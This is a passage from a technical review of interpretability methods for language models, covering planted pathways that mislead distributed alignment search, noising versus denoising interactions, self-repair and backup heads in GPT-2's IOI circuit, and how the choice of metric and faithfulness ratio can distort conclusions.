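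Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. They record each later MLP neuron's normal range on prompts that lead to the same answer, then repeat the patched run with every such neuron held within its range. The score is

(margin before − margin after) / typical margin on ordinary prompts

where the margin is the logit difference in favour of the answer given. Negative scores count as zero. A high score means that the answer depended on unusually high or low activity. A second version first moves each layer's activity towards similar natural activity, which can also remove unusual combinations of normal values.

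The table shows the lowest and highest average AUROC across the four models and two tasks.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Neurons held in range | Activity first moved towards natural examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units that are normally silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Extra input to one existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Extra input spread over 64 neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
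| Input spread over 128 neurons, all kept in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first row are almost guaranteed, because holding a silent unit in its normal range means switching it off. The last row is the hardest case, where every neuron stays in its usual range and only the combination is abnormal. There, the basic test scored no more than 0.70 in the three larger models. The second version did better on most pairs of model and task, but it scored 0.57 for gender in GPT-2 and 0.48 for gender in Qwen. Repeating one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware changed some scores by up to 0.21.

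Liu and Chen also found that DAS tends to select dormant pathways. They trained it on models containing the first three kinds of pathway and counted the successes in which the planted units supplied more than half of the margin. Such cases made up 81 to 100 percent of successes on the gender task but at most 7 percent on verb agreement in GPT-2, probably because the natural signal was easier to use there.

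The problem was worse when Liu and Chen limited DAS to directions where the real signal was weak. They excluded the 32 directions in which activations varied most and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of gender examples with these three kinds of pathway, mostly through the planted units.

### Reducing the risk

One remedy is to train the search to keep patched activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between a patched activation and the average of natural activations that should have the same meaning. In a Llama model, a small penalty reduced divergence from natural activations without lowering accuracy. In artificial data, it also helped alignments carry over to new classes. But Liu and Chen's results show that being close to natural activations at the patched site is not enough, and Grant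 and colleagues say their method isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways.

Liu and Chen instead penalised abnormal activity in later layers. On GPT-2's gender task, with the first three kinds of pathway, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted units from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. A search that excludes the real signal remains unreliable even with the penalty. The restricted search's remaining successes on the gender task still came almost entirely from the planted units. Liu and Chen have tried the penalty only on GPT-2.

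### How often it happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how common such pathways are, so Liu and Chen ran their basic test on the original models. They counted the successful interventions that lost more than one typical margin when later neurons were held in range. For full patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, the rate was at most 0.8 percent in every model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it was zero for full patches and 0.3 percent for DAS.

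The restricted search gave similar results in Pythia-6.9B. When it excluded the original DAS direction and one main direction of variation, it succeeded 2,232 times across the three tasks, and none of those successes crossed the threshold. A natural explanation is that the real signal extends over several directions, so excluding a few leaves some of it available. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that success in an unexpected direction need not mean that a dormant pathway is active.

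Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On verb agreement, 49 of 154 restricted successes crossed the threshold with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. On gender, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20, and involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range, not normally silent units. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm that the mechanism was wrong without a planted pathway to switch off. Holding neurons in range may also cause later layers to compensate, which would distort the estimate.

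The low rates elsewhere are reassuring about only some kinds of pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of right answers produced by the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6 percent when only the combination of neuron activations was abnormal. The test also leaves out attention heads and all positions except the last, and in the two largest models it covers only every second MLP layer.

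The misleading direction that started the dispute was inside an MLP in GPT-2, and it changed the answer by redirecting the name movers' attention, which the test does not hold in its normal range. Liu and Chen instead patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had already recommended as a safer place to search. The low rate for IOI is therefore good evidence about ordinary residual-stream patches but weak evidence about searches inside MLP layers.

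## Components that compensate for or depend on one another

Assumption A5 is that ablating one component doesn't change what the others contribute. If that is true, the change in output equals the ablated component's contribution. The assumption can fail because the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, or because later components change their outputs once the component is gone.

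### Two toy networks

Two components, m₁ and m₂, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. Suppose the network outputs the larger of the two:

Y = max(m₁, m₂)

Noising m₁ leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, so the effect is 0. Denoising m₁ raises the output from 0 to max(1, 0) = 1, so the effect is 1. If the network multiplies the two instead, Y = m₁ × m₂, the results reverse. Noising m₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and denoising it leaves the output at 1 × 0 = 0.

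The maximum works like a logical OR, since either component is enough, and the product works like an AND, since the network needs both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, ADDER, for components whose effects sum. It argues that a complete circuit must include every connection into an OR or an ADDER but only one connection into each AND, because losing any one input disables an AND. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) sorts connections using the two patching methods and labels those that both methods find as ADDER connections.

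### What noising and denoising measure

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact relation between the two methods in terms of the outputs of four runs. Y(clean) and Y(contrast) are the outputs on the two prompts. Y(clean, m′) is the output of the clean run with the component's contrast activation, and Y(contrast, m) is the output of the contrast run with its clean activation.

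noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, m′)

denoising effect = Y(contrast, m) − Y(contrast)

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(contrast, m) − Y(clean, m′) + Y(contrast)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the third, so

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The toy networks confirm this.

| Network | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(m₁, m₂) | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
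| m₁ × m₂ | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| m₁ + m₂ | 1 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 1 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". In a denoising run, only the component carries information from the clean prompt, and everything that bypasses it still comes from the contrast prompt. In a transformer, something always bypasses the component because the residual stream runs past every head and MLP layer.

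The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the pathways that carry it, and researchers use them inconsistently. Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of the "natural indirect effect" corresponds to denoising. Tyler VanderWeele, following earlier work by James Robins and Sander Greenland, uses that name for the quantity that noising measures and calls Pearl's quantity the "pure" indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele. Two papers that report a natural indirect effect may therefore be based on different experiments.

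Which effect counts as "pure" depends on how the researcher labels the two prompts. Swapping the labels turns every noising experiment into a denoising experiment, and the effect that used to include the interaction now counts as pure. The pure effect is no more correct than the other, because both are correct measurements of the same component in different contexts.

The interaction depends on how much the component changes between the prompts, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how nonlinear the later layers are:

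interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in what bypasses it, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the later computation, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the later layers add the two effects together. It tends to be small when the prompts produce similar activations. It was zero throughout 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked, so tests on compiled networks can easily miss this problem.

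### Heads that only one method finds

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small on the logit difference, using 1,000 IOI sentences and contrast prompts with three new names. The table gives the effects for some of the heads in the circuit, with their ranks among all 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
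|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

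Head 9.9 can restore much of the answer by itself, but replacing its output in an otherwise clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Noising head 9.6, the second-strongest name mover, raises the logit difference, so ranking heads by noising would place it among the most harmful heads in the network.

Denoising finds the name movers but misses most of what they rely on. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only 5.5 of them there. These heads help to locate a name that the contrast run does not contain. The denoising effect also varies widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

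The choice of contrast prompt has a large influence on how well the two rankings agree. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them was:

| Task and contrast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 0.513 |
| IOI, three new names | 0.509 |

The correlation fell to 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are in meaning. Similar wording is only a rough guide, though, because the contrasting prompts for the year task differ only in the last two digits of the starting year.

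Choosing contrasts on which noising and denoising agree can hide components that contribute mainly through interactions. Noising and denoising nearly agree when the names are swapped, but noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. These heads contribute almost entirely through interactions, which this contrast suppresses.

### Ablating groups of components

Single-component scores may not predict what happens when a researcher ablates many components at once. For two components A and B,

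cross-interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A − effect of ablating B

In the OR network, noising either component alone has no effect and noising both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. In the AND network, noising either component or both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. (These signs are the reverse of those in the earlier table, which compares noising with denoising for one component.) A larger group has one such term for every pair, every triple and so on, which gives more than 67 million terms for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

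Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit lowers it by 4.75. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been ablated.

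If the intact logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, ablating every head leaves it near zero, so the network has almost no preference between the names. Ablating only the circuit lowers it by 4.75, to about −1.2, which favours John, the wrong name. The remaining heads produce this preference when they work from a damaged residual stream. The 4.75 drop therefore includes their effect and overstates what the circuit itself contributed.

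All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head had negative cross-interactions, as expected if one head passes information to the other. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover had positive cross-interactions, which came from dependence rather than backup. For example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm that negative name mover 10.7 does, from 1.25 to 0.62, because 10.7 partly depends on 8.6. Researchers therefore cannot infer the kind of relationship from the sign of an interaction unless they also know whether each component helps or harms.

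Measuring cross-interactions can also correct a description of a circuit. An earlier study described the first MLP layers in the year task as mostly a chain, in which each layer relies on those before it. If MLP 3 simply relied on MLP 2, their cross-interaction should be negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured +0.134, which suggests that the two layers partly do the same job.

Losses can compound much more strongly in large groups. In the smallest MambaVision model, Kousar and Zia found that removing all the attention blocks caused a loss 6.96 times the sum of the single-block losses. A size-matched null that kept the disturbances in different blocks aligned with one another caused a loss 2.52 times the sum of its own single-block losses. Content therefore accounts for much of the compounding in whole groups. But for three of the four pairs of blocks with the strongest interactions,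 the aligned null produced nearly the same interaction as the ablation. Two disturbances of a certain size may interact regardless of their content, so tests of interactions need a size-matched null, just as tests of single effects do.

### Self-repair

Self-repair is the name for later components making up for part of the loss when an earlier one is ablated. Measuring it requires a component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to a logit with every later component held fixed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

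self-repair = direct effect lost − actual fall in the logit

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Wang and colleagues found self-repair in the backup name movers and guessed that it came from training with dropout, which would favor networks that still work when some of their parts fail. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have encouraged it in GPT-2.

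McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. They expected this ablation to do at least as much harm as losing the layer's direct effect, since it could also disrupt later layers. For most layers it did less harm. In one example, when they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more. MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

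Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in models from several families, using ordinary text. The models showed self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

### Rescaling and counterweights

Self-repair does not require a component that takes over the lost function. If an ablation shrinks the residual stream from size S to size S′, the rescaling before the logits (LayerNorm in GPT-2) enlarges everything that remains. For a head with nothing but this step after it,

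change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect lost

In an invented example where the original logit is 12, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27. The 2 percent rescaling makes up for almost half of the loss, without any component responding to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. Holding the scale fixed during the ablation removes this effect.

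Rescaling should matter less for a logit difference, because the formula then multiplies 0.02 by the original difference instead of by a single large logit. For an IOI difference of 3.56, the product is only 0.07. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) also measured a difference between answers, which may be one reason why it attributes at most 4.5 percent of the compensation it examined to rescaling.

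Compensation can also come from a component that was already counteracting the ablated one. Suppose component P adds 1 to the right answer's logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7, so that together they contribute 0.3. Ablating P also removes N's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The self-repair is 0.7, and it occurs because N stops subtracting, not because another component switches on.

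The same example shows that self-repair and interaction are different quantities. If P outputs 0 on the contrast prompt, noising P and denoising P both give 0.3, and the interaction is zero. Agreement between noising and denoising therefore does not establish A5.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such counterweights explain self-repair generally. They gradually changed the signal in an important component from its value on one prompt to its value on a prompt with the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component contributed. The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay level up to some point and then rise, whereas that of a counterweight should follow a straight line. On a task of judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 candidates in four models responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions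 at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights.

This is good evidence that much self-repair is gradual, but weaker evidence for a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. They also chose the true-or-false candidates because these write words connected with truth, which may favour components that directly oppose or support the answer.

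*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both mechanisms in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, backup heads contributed more and heads that suppress copied words suppressed less. When they instead kept the retrieval heads and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads, the suppressing heads still suppressed less, as counterweights should, but the backup heads barely changed. Losing direct input from the retrieval heads is therefore not enough to make the backup heads respond.

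### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

A component that does nothing on ordinary prompts has the same score as an irrelevant one under any method that examines components singly in the intact network. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with a chosen primary set of components present and once with it removed:

score = size of the candidate's effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect with the set present

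A backup scores high because it matters more after the removal, and a component that matters equally before and after it scores zero. The score includes the candidate's interactions with every combination of the removed components, but computing it takes only two runs per candidate, plus two runs shared by all candidates.

Gong and colleagues removed the three IOI name movers as their primary set. The score then ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40 percent, so the result depends on which heads are missing. Holding the LayerNorm scale fixed raised the 94.1 percent figure to 98.3 percent, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

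However, the benchmark somewhat favours the method. Wang and colleagues labelled heads as backups because they had large direct effects after the name movers were removed, so a method that looks for growth in those effects after the same removal has an advantage.

A further experiment tested whether the backups cause the repair. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then repeated the removal while holding the backups at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by another 0.57, to about 1.7. The backups therefore contribute to the repair, but the network kept two thirds of its original logit difference even with their outputs fixed.

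The negative name movers probably account for some of the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 10.7, which normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, raises it by 0.27 after the name movers are ablated.

Their results also show that the eight backup heads behave differently from one another, and "backup" is a misleading label for several of them. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The largest change was in head 11.2, which ordinarily favours the wrong name. It lowered the logit difference by 0.36 when the name movers were present and raised it by 0.24 when they were not. This accounts for more than half of the total change across the eight heads, which was about 1.06.

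Outside IOI, the evidence for conditional co-ablation is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, the score correlated positively with how much repair each head performed, but the average correlation was only 0.12. A researcher must also supply the primary set, so the method can extend a circuit but cannot find one from scratch.

### Whether to remove interactions or report them

One response to interactions is to try to eliminate them by using denoising alone or choosing very similar prompts. Anyone who wants a modular description, in which each component makes a fixed contribution, has a reason to do this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against it because on IOI, denoising misses the heads that locate the repeated name, and similar prompts hide the induction heads. They recommend treating the interaction as a finding. A large negative value suggests that something offsets or duplicates the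 component, and a large positive value that the component works only in combination with others.

It is better to report both effects. This takes one extra patched run per component, and a difference between the two indicates that neither measures the component's importance in general. Interpreting the interactions is harder. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could match them to roles because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by ablating whole groups. In a network whose functions are spread over many components, the interactions might not correspond to clear roles.

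Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is only a modest problem for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Such a component can lose much of its measured effect to self-repair and still stand out. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about the 70 percent figure, since the remaining 30 percent of a large effect is still easy to see. This argument applies to typical components, but name movers are not typical. It fails for head 9.6, a name mover whose noising effect has the wrong sign.

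### Whether a backup belongs to the circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda remark that backups fit poorly with the usual definition of a circuit. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the one that would have produced it if the first had been ablated.

Faithfulness gives little reason to include backups. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller IOI circuit with no backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full network's. The 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. They included the backups because of a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the network to respond alike when both lose the same set of components K:

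incompleteness = | score of the circuit without K − score of the network without K |

If a network contains two identical circuits in parallel and either can perform the task alone, a proposed circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. But its incompleteness is large, because the network still works after that circuit's components are removed, while the proposed circuit has nothing left.

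The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole group of heads, but when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case, they found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The documented backups evidently did not include everything that compensates. Gong and colleagues, who considered only the removal of the name movers, reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 by adding the eight heads with the highest scores. Adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, even though ablating those heads matched ablating the documented backups much less closely. Low incompleteness therefore does not show that the added heads are the right ones.

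Whether a circuit hypothesis should include a backup head depends on what the hypothesis is meant to predict. If it covers only how GPT-2 small answers ordinary IOI prompts, it can leave out a head that contributes almost nothing on them, but it has to include that head if it also covers what happens when the name movers fail. The choice can also depend on the prompts, since Rushing and Nanda report that some backup name movers copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. Researchers who include backups should state which losses the backups respond to and by how much, because otherwise they could cite a backup to explain away any ablation that does no harm.

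## The measure of the effect

GPT-2 small outputs a logit for each of about 50,000 tokens, and the researcher usually reduces these to one number. Assumption A6 is that this number tracks the behaviour the hypothesis is about. The choice matters because a patch can change one measure greatly and leave another unchanged.

### Six measures

Let z(t) be the logit of token t. For the IOI sentence, the common measures are:

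- Probability: P(Mary) = exp(z(Mary)) divided by the sum of exp(z(t)) over all tokens.
- Log probability: the natural logarithm of P(Mary).
- Logit difference: z(Mary) − z(John).
- KL divergence: the sum over all tokens of P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)), where P is the intact network's output and Q is the patched network's.
- Rank: Mary's place when the tokens are in order of their logits.
- Accuracy: the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first.

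Suppose a network can continue a prompt only with "Mary", "John" or "the". One patch lowers the logits of both names by 2, and another raises the logit of "John" by 1.

| | Intact | Both names lowered | John raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of Mary, John, "the" | 5, 2, 4 | 3, 0, 4 | 5, 3, 4 |
| Probability of Mary | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Log probability of Mary | −0.35 | −1.33 | −0.41 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 | 2 |
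| KL divergence | 0 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Rank of Mary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer | right | wrong | right |

The first patch has no effect when measured by logit difference, but a large harmful effect when measured by probability. The second removes a third of the behaviour by logit difference, but does very little by probability. Which measure is appropriate depends on the hypothesis. The first patch is irrelevant to how the network chooses between the two names, because it only makes names in general less likely. It does matter to a hypothesis about how the network comes to answer "Mary", because it stops the network from doing so. Accuracy can support either conclusion, since a researcher who lets the network choose only between the two names would count all three outputs as right.

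### The case for logit difference

Zhang and Nanda favour logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, partly because it is unaffected by components that promote all names equally. It also suits transformers, because a component's output adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, while its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but a probability of 0.001 only to 0.007.

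The other measures can also miss effects. Log probability hardly rises once the right answer is nearly certain, even if the gap between its logit and the others keeps growing. Rank and accuracy change only when one token overtakes another. If several components contribute, only the one that happens to push the right answer past another token may show an effect on these two measures.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations to a run in which "Mary" had replaced the second "John". The original answer's probability in that run averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. A head needed an effect below −0.027 to count as harmful. Negative name mover 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it went undetected, although they did detect it using logit difference. When the contrast prompt had three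 unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and neither of the two negative name movers was detected using probability. This is mainly a problem for denoising. In a noising experiment, the right answer starts at a probability of about one half, which leaves room for it to rise when a harmful head is disrupted.

The measure can change where a behaviour seems to take place. Meng and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of restoring MLP outputs there with the total at the subject's middle tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping the subject, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference.

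### What logit difference leaves out

A logit difference also grows when the wrong answer's logit falls, so a patch that only damages the network can appear to restore the behaviour in a denoising experiment, where the wrong answer starts with the higher logit. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the contrast run. A patch that damages the network so badly that both names get equal logits raises the difference to 0. The measured effect is then 3.5/7 = 0.5, which counts as restoring half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's logit or log probability separately.

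The result also depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. In the table above, using "the" instead of "John" gives a difference of 1 in the intact network, −1 after the first patch and 1 after the second, which reverses the conclusion about both patches. Mueller and colleagues subtract the logit of the correct answer to the contrast prompt. They point out that if that answer is a random name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a name that isn't in the sentence. A head that raised the logits of Mary and John equally would then seem to be doing the task.

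Some behaviours have no obvious pair of answers to compare. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences that at first suggest the wrong structure. If a sentence starts with "After the politician signed the bill", a comma next means the politician signed the bill, while "was" means "the bill" begins a new clause. Hanna and Mueller compared the scores of these two continuations. On some sentences of another type, the smaller of their two models gave both continuations low probabilities. The likeliest next word was "to", which doesn't settle the reading, so they dropped that type from the rest of the study.

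Zhang and colleagues compare the right answer with the highest-scoring wrong answer from a list of candidates. This avoids choosing one wrong answer in advance, but the highest-scoring one may be a different word before and after a patch. KL divergence requires no list, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

They suggest calculating several measures, treating agreement as stronger evidence, and trusting logit difference most when the measures disagree. But agreement is not conclusive. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same search method. They checked how often the circuit that scored better on one set of prompts did worse on a second set, usually meaning that it matched the full network's answers less often. On four tasks in pretrained language models, with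 resampled activations, this happened for 18.0 percent of pairs with KL divergence, 17.6 percent with probability difference and 16.4 percent with logit difference. Across three kinds of replacement value, the worse circuit scored better on all three measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

Most of these mistakes were small. Only 144 of the 1,354 involved a loss of five percentage points or more, and each set had just 100 prompts, so chance differences between the sets probably explain some of the mistakes. The standard for "worse" is also a measure of an ablated network. But chance does not explain every mistake. Geng and colleagues took 100 mistakes that persisted on both sets of prompts and restored some of the intact network's signals to the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a combination of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets. The replacement values had therefore contributed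 to these mistakes, and switching from one measure to another would not have fixed that.

### Faithfulness as a ratio

Researchers usually rescale a circuit's score so that they can compare tasks:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full network's score − score with everything ablated)

This assumes that the fully ablated network shows none of the behaviour, that the full network shows all of it, and that the two networks' scores are far apart. The formula can also give results below 0 or above 1.

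Negative components are one reason faithfulness can exceed 1. Suppose the helpful heads add 7 to the logit difference, the negative heads subtract 3.5, and the score with everything ablated is 0. The full network scores 3.5. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and no negative heads also scores 3.5, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. Adding the remaining helpful heads raises faithfulness to 2, and adding the negative heads brings it back down to 1. The incomplete circuit has the same faithfulness as the complete one, and faithfulness falls when the researcher adds negative heads that belong in the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

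Whether a faithfulness score of 2 is good depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues therefore plot faithfulness against circuit size and report two numbers. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform well, even if they outperform the full network. The area between the curve and 1 grows with any departure from the full network's performance, so a score of 2 is as bad as a score of 0.

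Hanna and Mueller's circuits gave some of the strangest published values. Their circuits consist of features, the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder.

| Network | Sentence | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
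| Gemma-2-2b | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

They think the 3.48 means they missed many features that favour the comma. When they lowered the threshold for including features, faithfulness moved slowly and unsteadily towards 1. They attribute Gemma's 0.07 to the small number of features for a network of that size. Getting close to 1 took hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to interpret by hand. They claim to have found only the mechanism's most influential features.

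The way they averaged may also have contributed to the 3.48. They calculated a ratio for each sentence and then took the mean, and their dataset has only 24 sentences of each type. If the full network and the fully ablated one score almost the same on a sentence, its ratio can be large enough to dominate the mean.

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, show how unstable the ratio is on single prompts. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that explain its answer to one multiple-choice question at a time. The score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, and the model's score on a contrast prompt serves as the zero point. (The scores below are rounded, so they don't reproduce the ratios exactly.)

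| Question | Full network | Contrast prompt | Circuit | Faithfulness | Bounded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the second question, the model did better on the contrast prompt than on the original. The denominator is therefore negative, and a circuit that does worse than the full network gets a score above 1. Wu and Barez propose a bounded version:

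1 − min( |full network − circuit| / |full network − contrast prompt|, 1 )

This measure treats scores that are too high and too low alike and stays between 0 and 1, but it still divides by the same gap. The circuit for the first question missed the full network's score by 0.14 and got 0, while the same miss on the third question would have given about 0.67.

### Averaging over prompts

Dividing one average by another prevents a single tiny denominator from dominating the result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate faithfulness this way in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Two invented prompts illustrate a different weakness of this method. The score with everything ablated is 0 on both.

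| | Full network | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 | 5.88 |

The average of the ratios is 5.88, which is absurd. The ratio of the averages is exactly 1, which looks perfect, but the circuit is wrong by 1 on each prompt, and the two errors cancel because they have opposite signs.

A component's effects can cancel when they are averaged across prompts. Suppose a head always adds 2 to the logit of whichever name comes first in an IOI sentence. This raises the logit difference when the correct name comes first and lowers it otherwise. If each order occurs in half the sentences, ablating the head leaves the average logit difference unchanged, even though it changes the output on every prompt. Plotting the effects prompt by prompt, or averaging them separately for each order, would reveal the effect. So would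 KL divergence, which cannot cancel across prompts because it is never negative.

Using single prompts instead does not solve the problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out that a poor circuit can match the full network on one input by luck. Adding connections may then worsen the match on that input, lowering its faithfulness score, even as the circuit gets closer to the network on all other inputs.

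### A difference between tokens that looked like a difference between layers

Averages can also mislead when a researcher compares two kinds of text. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a common experiment in which a researcher disturbs the early or late layers of a language model and measures the loss of accuracy on mathematics and on ordinary prose. If disturbing the early layers does extra harm to accuracy on mathematics, the researcher concludes that those layers specialise in mathematics.

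Li and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with solutions, and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They disturbed the first or last third of the layers by moving each layer's output 20 percent of the way towards its average. They then measured how accurately the model predicted the token three places ahead. With damage defined as the fall in accuracy, they calculated

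effect = (early damage on GSM8K − early damage on Wikitext) − (late damage on GSM8K − late damage on Wikitext)

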